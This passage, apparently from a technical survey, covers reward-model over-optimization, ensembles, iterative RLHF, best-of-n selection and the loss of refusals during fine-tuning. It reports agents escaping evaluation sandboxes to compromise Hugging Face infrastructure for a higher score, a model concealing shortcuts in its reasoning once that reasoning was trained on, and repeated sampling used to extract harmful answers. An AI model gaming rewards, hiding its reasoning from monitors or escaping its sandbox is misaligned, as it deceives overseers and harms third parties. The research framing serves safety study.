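If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If quality falls instead, the most likely cause is that the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons that people judged, the reward model would learn that length is good. A policy trained on it might then write answers far longer than any of those, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

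### The over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters because human judges would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and evaluated the results with the gold model.

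They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of its divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, meaning the gold model's score, followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the slope of the curve is $1 - 0.2d$, so true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = 10$ and is negative after that.

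These numbers only illustrate the shape. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4, and a $d$ of 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. Where true reward peaked within that range, $\beta$ was larger relative to $\alpha$ than in the example.

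Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that data helps very slowly. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, performance grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ the divergence the policy is allowed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing. Doubling the performance at that point would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

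Methods that do without a reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Newer systems have attacked the infrastructure around a score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environments and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better evaluation score.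 Improving a reward model only addresses errors in its scores, so it would not prevent an attack like this.

### Keeping the policy close

The usual defense is a KL penalty, which relies on the reward model being accurate near the starting policy and on the policy staying there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty therefore can't make a flawed reward model more accurate, and the developer still has to guess how much movement is safe. The reward model's scores don't help with that guess, because they keep rising after true reward has started to fall.

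The penalty also averages over all prompts, so the divergence can be small even when behavior changes greatly on a few of them. If, on one prompt in 1,000, a policy now always gives an answer that used to have a probability of one in a million, the average divergence is only $0.001 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 0.014, which makes $d$ about 0.12. If that prompt is a dangerous request, the policy has completely lost a safeguard while staying well within its limit.

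### Reward models that disagree

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, on the assumption that their errors differ. One way to use it is to lower an answer's average score when the models disagree:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{variance}$$

Suppose five models all score one answer 6, and score another 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2. The second answer has the higher mean, 7, but its variance is 13.6, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1 its score drops to 5.64. The policy then learns to prefer the first answer, on which the models agree.

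An ensemble of reward models doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake. Models trained on the same comparisons can all learn to favor longer responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

Formenti and colleagues measured how well disagreement within an ensemble reveals errors. They trained five preference models, which predict directly which of two answers people would prefer, on separate sets of prompts, using labels from a language model instead of people. On the 10% of new comparisons where the models disagreed least, the ensemble picked the right answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% on the 10% where they disagreed most. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right prediction, the models' disagreement, measured as variance, was higher on the wrong one about 67% of the time. Disagreement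 is therefore a useful warning, but the models sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

In adversarial reward training, developers search for exploits before the policy finds them and train the reward model to score them lower. Adv-RM (Bukharin et al., 2025) trains a model to write answers that the target reward model rates highly but a second reward model does not. The method assumes that most of these answers are overrated and that they resemble the exploits a policy would later find. The search misses exploits that both reward models rate highly. As with TAR, the protection depends on which attacks the developer's search covers.

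### Calculating how the policy will respond

Bilevel methods calculate how the policy will react to the reward model instead of searching for exploits. PARL, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, treats the reward model as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the policy as the follower. The developer judges the reward model by the policy it leads to, and so needs to know how changing the reward model would change that policy.

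Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters, $J$ the policy's training objective and $\theta^*(\phi)$ the policy parameters that maximize it. At a maximum the gradient of $J$ is zero, and it must still be zero after a small change in $\phi$. This gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J$$

The last factor is how much a change in the reward model shifts the policy's gradient. The inverse Hessian converts that shift into how far the policy must move for its gradient to return to zero.

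For example, suppose a policy chooses only the length of its answers, $L$, in hundreds of words. The reward model gives $w$ points per hundred words, and a penalty of $L^2/8$ stands in for the KL penalty, so the policy maximizes $J = wL - L^2/8$. The formula gives $dL^*/dw = 4$ for the optimal length $L^*$, so raising $w$ by 0.1 makes the answers 40 words longer.

This calculation doesn't require the model's state at every step, as differentiating through a simulated training run does. But it assumes that training reaches a single best policy, and developers often stop RLHF well before that to avoid over-optimization. The Hessian of a large language model is also far too big to invert, so using the method on such models requires an approximation.

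### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Many developers now use iterative RLHF, in which they train the policy for a while, collect new human judgments of its answers, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and repeat. This trains the reward model on the kinds of answers the current policy writes, including those that exploit the reward model's earlier errors.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, true reward rises by

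$$\beta\,d\log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, one round gives a true reward of 7.7 and four rounds give 9.1. The four-round estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to be as good a guide as the last.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader, since its answers determine what the reward model learns next. Ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors instead of correcting them. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

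Honest judgments can fail to correct the reward model, as the example of the policy that chooses only its answer length shows. Let $L$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let the true quality of an answer be $L(10-L)$, which is highest, at 25, for 500 words. The reward model can only give $w$ points per hundred words, so it can't represent a best length. After each retraining, it scores the policy's current answers correctly, so $w = 10 - L$.

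The policy starts at 200 words, where quality is 16 and $w$ is 8. Treating $w$ as fixed, it gains by writing more as long as $w$ is greater than $L/4$. If it takes small steps and the reward model is retrained after each one, the policy passes 500 words, where $w$ is still 5, and stops at 800, where $w$ is 2. Quality rises to 25 at 500 words and falls back to 16 by 800. Throughout, the reward model scores the policy's current answers accurately but misjudges slightly longer ones.

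A policy that anticipated the retraining would use the full derivative of its objective:

$$\frac{dJ}{dL} = \underbrace{w - \frac{L}{4}}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} + \underbrace{L\,\frac{dw}{dL}}_{\text{steering term}} = 10 - L - \frac{L}{4} - L$$

This is zero at about 444 words, where quality is 24.7. The steering term accounts for how longer answers lower $w$. Gauthier and colleagues derive the same decomposition for policies and reward models with many parameters. Their proofs assume that the reward model always has a single best fit, which isn't generally true of large neural networks.

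### A policy that takes retraining into account

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's reward. The exact term measures how training the reward model on an answer would change its scores for everything the policy writes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the policy therefore gets a bonus for answers that push the reward model toward overrating them, so a policy that anticipates retraining might also learn to manipulate it.

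Calculating the exact term requires another inverse Hessian, so FPO uses a simpler estimate. It considers only how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. For a reward model $r$ that learns by squared error from true quality $U$, the estimate is

$$-\big(r - U\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

This is negative whenever the reward model overrates the answer, and largest where one training example would change the score most. The simplification also removes much of the incentive to manipulate, because honest labels always pull an answer's own score toward its true quality.

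In practice $U$ is unknown. A second version of FPO therefore compares the two most recent reward models and uses

$$r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$$

If retraining lowered an answer's score from 8 to 6, the older model was probably overrating it, and the answer gets a correction of $-2$ times a chosen weight. The derivation holds only for answers that were in the retraining data, but FPO applies the correction to new answers.

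Gauthier and colleagues first tested the version of FPO that has access to true quality on a small, ten-dimensional artificial problem. The ordinary policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it and stayed. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, as in the answer-length example. A larger reward model helped considerably, so developers who already have one may gain less from FPO.

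The test on language models was also small. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, and only the last layer of the reward model was retrained. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers, the reward model picked one, and the policy learned to make that answer more probable. Another copy of Llama supplied the preferences. The resulting models then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and Qwen3.5-9B compared their answers.

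The version of FPO that used the true preferences beat ordinary iterative RLHF on 440 questions and lost on 256. This comparison overstates FPO's practical value, because that version could consult the stand-in for human judges when picking each answer, and the ordinary method could not. The version without that access won on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. This small gain doesn't show whether the ordinary policy had collapsed or was only a little worse.

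Cai and colleagues describe another such game, STA-RLHF, which also makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. The game in SGPO instead trains the policy against the worst preferences within a limited distance of the observed ones, which suits scarce or noisy data. The choice of leader is partly a modeling decision, since in iterative RLHF the policy and reward model are each repeatedly updated in response to the other.

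### A search for comparisons that split an ensemble

Retraining works better if people judge the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Formenti and colleagues published a game in October 2026 that searches for them. One policy, the leader, writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A second policy, the follower, sees it and writes an alternative $y'$. The follower tries to make the five preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader tries to prevent that:

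$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the leader's policy and $\omega$ is the follower's. Both also have KL penalties, which keep their answers readable. The leader's resistance is meant to stop the follower from relying on quirks of one fixed opponent. In a separate test, a follower trained against a learning leader followed instructions better than one trained against a fixed leader.

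The researchers set a threshold that 10% of the comparisons from the untrained policies exceeded. They then counted how often comparisons from the trained policies exceeded it, and how often the ensemble was wrong.

| Share of all comparisons | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement above the threshold | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Above the threshold and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
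| Wrong, at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The trained policies produced more than twice as many errors that the threshold would flag, even though the ensemble made fewer errors on their comparisons overall. People would have to judge every flagged comparison, and about 30% of those from the trained policies were errors. The rate for the untrained policies was roughly 44%, estimated from the table and based on only about 160 flagged comparisons. If that estimate is right, the game finds more errors per comparison generated but fewer per human judgment, so it may not save money, because human judgments usually cost far more than generating comparisons. It could still be worthwhile if it finds the errors that a policy would later exploit, which the experiment did not test.

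Formenti and colleagues used small models and simple tasks, and had a language model judge what was an error. They did not retrain the preference models on the comparisons they found, so it is unknown whether retraining would make the models harder to exploit.

### A follower that improves the answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same order of moves for a different purpose. Their follower tries to write an answer that people would prefer to the leader's, and the leader tries to write one that is hard to improve on:

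$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$. The full version adds KL penalties for both players.

This game can handle preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A reward model has to score one of the three highest, and the comparisons in its training data determine which. The follower instead learns to respond to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. If a user keeps asking for improvements, their favorite is certain to appear within three answers. Three independent random draws would include it only 70% of the time.

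Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters this way. The follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time and the leader's 60.5%. But the judge was the preference model that both players had trained against, so we can't tell from these figures whether the players had learned to exploit its errors. An 8-billion-parameter version also did well when an outside judge, GPT-4, compared answers. The length-corrected win rates were 8.8% for the starting model, 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. The follower obeyed exact instructions less reliably than the starting model (61.9% compared with 67.5%), perhaps because its prompt also contains the leader's answer.

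Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate and representative preference model. The follower gives the leader a stronger opponent, but both train against the same preference model, so an error in it affects the training of both. Formenti and colleagues' leader, which was trained only to avoid disagreement, did about as well as Pásztor and colleagues' leader, winning 50.7% of the time in a direct comparison.

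### Keeping a signal out of training

A developer can also keep some information about the policy's behavior out of training, so that no reward directly encourages the policy to distort it. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is a good candidate, because models often state there that they are about to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the written reasoning affected the reward. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

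Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. The affected run was not part of any production model.

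A developer who withholds a signal from training can't use it to train the behavior away directly, and withholding it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. It does help the developer notice over-optimization. For example, the scores of a second reward model that the policy never trains on can show when to stop. This works only while the developer uses those scores sparingly, because comparing hundreds of training runs and keeping the one that scores highest also optimizes against the second model.

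## Training a model for the way its answers will be selected

Choosing among many answers from one model is also a form of optimization. It changes no weights, but it can still exploit a scorer's errors, as the over-optimization curves for best-of-$n$ showed. A developer can use it to get better answers from a finished model, and an attacker can use it to get a harmful answer from a model that nearly always refuses.

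Both rely on the same arithmetic. If a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each draw has a 10% chance of producing a good answer, four draws have a 34% chance of producing at least one. The same calculation gave the 63% chance, mentioned earlier, of getting past a 99% refusal rate in 100 draws. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer would have to reduce harmful answers from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. An attacker could then get back to 63% by drawing 10,000 times.

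Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 draws per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model graded the answers, and its errors add up over repeated draws. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms explain only part of Llama's.

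Testing for such rare answers by brute force takes a great many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, they count that answer as a thousandth of one. This lets them estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so an attacker may do better by rephrasing a request than by repeating it.

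### A reward that accounts for selection

Ordinary RLHF improves the average single answer. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, instead train the policy $\pi$ for a known selection procedure $T$. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; W\big(T_\pi \succ T_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $T_\pi$ describes the answers that remain after selection. $W$ is the win rate, the probability that the trained model's selected answer scores higher than the starting model's, with ties counting as half.

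They prove that for any selection procedure, ordinary RLHF finds the best policy if the developer first transforms the reward in the right way. The proof is short. RLHF with reward $R$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, so the reward $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ leads to any desired policy $\pi^*$. This is less useful than it sounds, because the developer would need to know the best policy already. A second theorem says more about what the reward means:

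$$R(y) = \frac{\partial W}{\partial \pi(y)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^*}$$

An answer's reward is how much the win rate after selection would rise if that answer became slightly more probable. This reward still depends on $\pi^*$, and computing it exactly is infeasible for a language model.

In the practical method, Balashankar and colleagues first calibrate the reward. For each training prompt, they draw 100 answers from the starting model and replace an answer's raw score with the share of those answers that score lower. An answer that scores higher than 87 of them gets 0.87. Calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever scale the reward model uses, so the researchers can search for a good transformation on a simple simulated model and reuse it on a real one.

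For best-of-$n$, the training reward is $e^{tu}$, where $u$ is the calibrated score. For worst-of-$n$, where an attacker keeps the lowest-scoring answer, it is $-e^{-tu}$. Setting $t$ to 10 works well for four draws in both cases. With the best-of-$n$ reward, raising $u$ from 0.9 to 1 covers 63% of the range of possible rewards, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 covers less than 1%. Training therefore favors occasional excellent answers and does little about bad ones. With the worst-of-$n$ reward, most of the reward comes from avoiding the bottom tenth.

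In tests with Google's PaLM 2, the method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best existing method. It raised the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger model judged the answers and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The harmlessness result means the worst of four answers was more often better than the starting model's worst of four, but it doesn't show that the answer was safe. Four draws is also very few for an attack, compared with 10,000.

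### When more draws stop helping

Selection can only be as good as the reward model that scores the answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good and the reward model correctly gives them 0.9. Another 0.1% are worthless but get a score of 1, and all other answers get 0. Best-of-$n$ returns a good answer if the draws include at least one good answer and no overrated one, which has probability $0.999^n - 0.899^n$. This is 34% for four draws, peaks at about 95% for 44, and falls to 37% for 1,000.

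Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this result. They compare best-of-$n$ with a better policy $\pi^*$ and show that its expected quality falls short by at most roughly

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

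$R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. $C$ measures coverage, and it is lower, which is better, when the starting model is more likely to give the answers that $\pi^*$ would give. If $\pi^*$ always gives one answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100.

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because more draws bring in rare answers, where the reward model can be badly wrong even when its average error is small. In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, so the second term reaches 1 at 1,000 draws and the bound guarantees nothing. The best $n$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which vary by prompt and which the developer usually doesn't know.

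Even with the best $n$, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the theoretical limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues reach that limit with a pessimistic method, which aims to return answers with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of draws, then accepts or rejects answers at random so that each appears with about the right probability. A high score makes an answer more likely, but only up to a multiple set by $\beta$, however many draws there are. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.05, the overrated answer appears about 1.2% of the time even with unlimited draws. Best-of-1,000 returns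 it 63% of the time.

The experiments show a smaller advantage. With 8,192 draws and a small reward model, best-of-$n$ lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on grade-school math by 5.6% relative to single answers, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the largest reward model, both raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison favors the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept $n$ fixed for best-of-$n$.

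Sriraman and Block (2026) later qualified the theory in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They note that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so win rate is a more natural measure than average reward. They prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate, and that the pessimistic method can do much worse. They also propose a simpler variant that avoids the over-optimization best-of-$n$ still suffers with too many draws. Win rate is a questionable measure for a safeguard, though, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as a single loss.

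### Choosing $n$ from logged data

A company that uses someone else's model may have a log of past prompts, with one answer to each and a record of how well it worked. In October 2026, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed how to choose $n$ from such a log without access to the model's probabilities. If a logged answer outscores a share $F$ of fresh answers to the same prompt, and no two answers tie, best-of-$n$ would return it

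$$w_n = n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

times as often as a single draw would. For best-of-8, that is about 3.8 times for an answer that beats 90% of the others, and 0.06 times for one that beats half.

The method first predicts how good the selected answers would be. It then corrects the prediction by adding the average of $w_n$ times the difference between each logged outcome and its predicted value. The estimate is reliable in large samples even if the predictions are poor. The company can pick the $n$ with the highest estimated value. A more cautious rule is to pick the $n$ whose improvement over single answers has the highest lower confidence bound, and to keep $n$ at 1 if no such bound is above zero.

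The cautious rule helped most in a test where a weak reward model scored answers from Qwen3.5-4B and drawing a single answer was already the best choice. Always drawing 256 answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The cautious rule chose a harmful $n$ in 14% of repetitions, compared with 73% for picking the highest estimate. The confidence bounds were meant to limit the cautious rule's rate to 5%, but that guarantee holds only for very large logs. At 256 draws, nearly 4,000 logged answers carried about as much information as 25, because best-of-256 would almost never return most of them.

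The guarantee also concerns average quality, so a larger $n$ could pass this test and still lead to a few dangerous answers. We also can't tell from the log how many times an attacker will try.

### If the number of draws is wrong

InfAlign requires the developer to choose a transformation before anyone uses the model. This is realistic for a company that trains a model and runs the selection itself, but much less so for an open-weight model, whose users may draw one answer or 10,000.

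Training a model to do well on a single attempt can make it worse when people sample it many times. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on math problems for four epochs. From the first epoch to the last, its accuracy on one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%, because it had become too confident in wrong answers. For example, given two problems, a model that always solves one and never the other scores 50% however often it tries, while a model that solves each 10% of the time scores 10% with one attempt but more than 50% with seven.

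Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, trained models for different numbers of draws and tested each with the others. When a perfect checker can recognize a correct answer, their method multiplies the usual training gradient by

$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability of giving the correct answer. For $n=64$, this is 0.72 if $p$ is 1% and practically zero if $p$ is 50%. Training therefore ignores problems that the model already solves half the time. The table shows the percentage of math problems solved at least once.

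| Training | 1 draw | 4 draws | 16 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| For 4 draws | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| For 16 draws | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| For 64 draws | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

Training for the wrong number of draws does little harm in this test. The model trained for 64 draws loses 2.3 points on a single draw, not much more than the standard error, and the model trained for 4 still beats ordinary fine-tuning at 64. Balashankar and colleagues found something similar. Their transformations for 2 and 4 draws both beat other methods at 2, 4 and 32 draws.

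The drop in single-draw reward was larger when Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a model to design proteins that balance the properties of a given protein. Training for best-of-8 raised the average reward with eight draws from 8.31 to 9.40, but lowered it with one draw from 7.26 to 5.67. They explain that the best-of-$n$ objective permits failures as long as one answer in the batch is excellent. If the failures are harmful answers, someone who draws only once has no selection step to filter them out.

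Developers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that early versions of a model did better with many sampled answers, and late versions did better with only one. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version gave a model that did well in both cases.

### If the selection rule is wrong

Training a model for the wrong selection rule could matter more than training it for the wrong $n$. There seem to be no published tests of a language model trained for best-of-$n$ and then attacked with worst-of-$n$. Balashankar and colleagues trained separate models for the two rules, but a deployed model may face both a user who keeps the best answer and an attacker who keeps the worst.

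A simple calculation suggests how much the rule can matter. Suppose the top 10% of a model's answers are good and the bottom 1% are harmful. One developer trains the model for best-of-$n$ until half its answers come from the original top 10%, with the rest spread evenly over the lower 90%. Another trains it for worst-of-$n$ until it never gives an answer from the original bottom 40%. Both trained models have a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original.

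| Model | Good answer in 4 draws | Harmful answer in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 63% |
| Trained for best-of-$n$ | 94% | 43% |
| Trained for worst-of-$n$ | 52% | 0% |

Real training would not remove the worst answers so cleanly. But the best-of-$n$ model looks excellent to its intended users, and an attacker who keeps trying still has a good chance of succeeding.

Majority voting, which keeps the most common answer, conflicts with best-of-$n$ in another way. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that best-of-$n$ benefits from varied attempts, while voting needs the correct answer to be the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, best-of-20 with a perfect checker finds the correct answer 99% of the time, but voting almost always picks a wrong one given enough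 draws.

A developer who can't predict the rule can train against rare bad outcomes directly. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, do this for agents that run code and change files, where a single harmful action may be impossible to undo. In place of the average reward, they maximize its certainty equivalent, which in its standard form is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R}\big]$$

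Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 nine times in ten and $-5$ the tenth time, while a careful method always earns 0.3. The shortcut has the higher average, 0.4, but with $\lambda$ at 1 its certainty equivalent is $-2.7$. In tests on three open models, TAP made every agent safer than it was before training, while GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that maximizes average reward, made every agent less safe.

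TAP doesn't require a guess about $n$, but it can give extra weight only to failures that appear in the runs sampled during training. A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 draws will usually be missing from those runs, but an attacker who draws 10,000 times will probably find it.

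## When the later training is well meant

A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own guidelines, or a developer who trains one to write better code, can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, calls such a person an unintentional adversary, someone who runs an ordinary training procedure on harmless data without knowing what safety training removed or wanting to bring it back.

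### How much damage harmless data does

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning made models somewhat less safe. Later estimates of the damage range from almost none to almost total. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples, which raised attack success to as much as 85.7%. A comparison model that had learned to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy.

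Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found nearly the opposite. After they fine-tuned three released chat models on 1,000 ordinary instructions, the models' answers to harmful requests from AdvBench still averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5.

Both groups used instructions from the Alpaca collection, so the data probably doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which reduced the early damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments too. The model that Guo and colleagues examined most closely had also learned its refusals from a research dataset, while the released models may have had more thorough safety training. Training settings also matter. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) used harmless examples selected for the damage they do, and harmfulness climbed to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005.

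### Why refusals are easily lost

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to what the model has to unlearn. They built harmless requests that a model initially tended to refuse and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these pairs raised average harmfulness on AdvBench to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 for openly harmful data. In matched datasets with identical answers, harmfulness rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the share of requests the model initially refused rose from 6% to 88%.

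The loss of safety also depended on whether a simple surface cue marked the requests the model tended to refuse. When one did, the model apparently learned to ignore the cue, and only 5% of harmful requests succeeded afterward. Without a usable cue, 69% succeeded, although the initial refusal rates were almost the same. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. A clinic or a security company could produce similar data by accident, since many of its legitimate questions sound dangerous.

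Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training can damage refusals even if its first steps don't touch them. Suppose a model has one parameter $u$ for coding and another, $s$, for refusals. Both start at 0, and moving $s$ costs $\frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ in safety. Let the coding loss be

$$L(u,s) = -u - c\,u\,s$$

At the start, the gradient points entirely along $u$, so coding and safety don't seem to conflict. But $s$ moves at a rate of $cu$, which grows as $u$ does. After a short training time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$, so the damage to safety is about

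$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{c\,t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least this fast in models with many parameters if the two losses are coupled in this way. The developer could solve the two-parameter problem by freezing $s$, but in a real network the sensitive directions can change as the parameters move. The theorem describes how fast the damage grows but not how large it gets, so if $c$ is tiny, a normal fine-tuning run may end before anyone notices a difference.

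Others have blamed the loss of safety on particular examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on examples with high conflict, examples with low conflict, and random examples, and all three sets did comparable damage. They argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Signals favoring refusal still grew from layer to layer, but signals favoring compliance grew more. Copying activations between the safe and fine-tuned models affected refusals most when done in the final layer.

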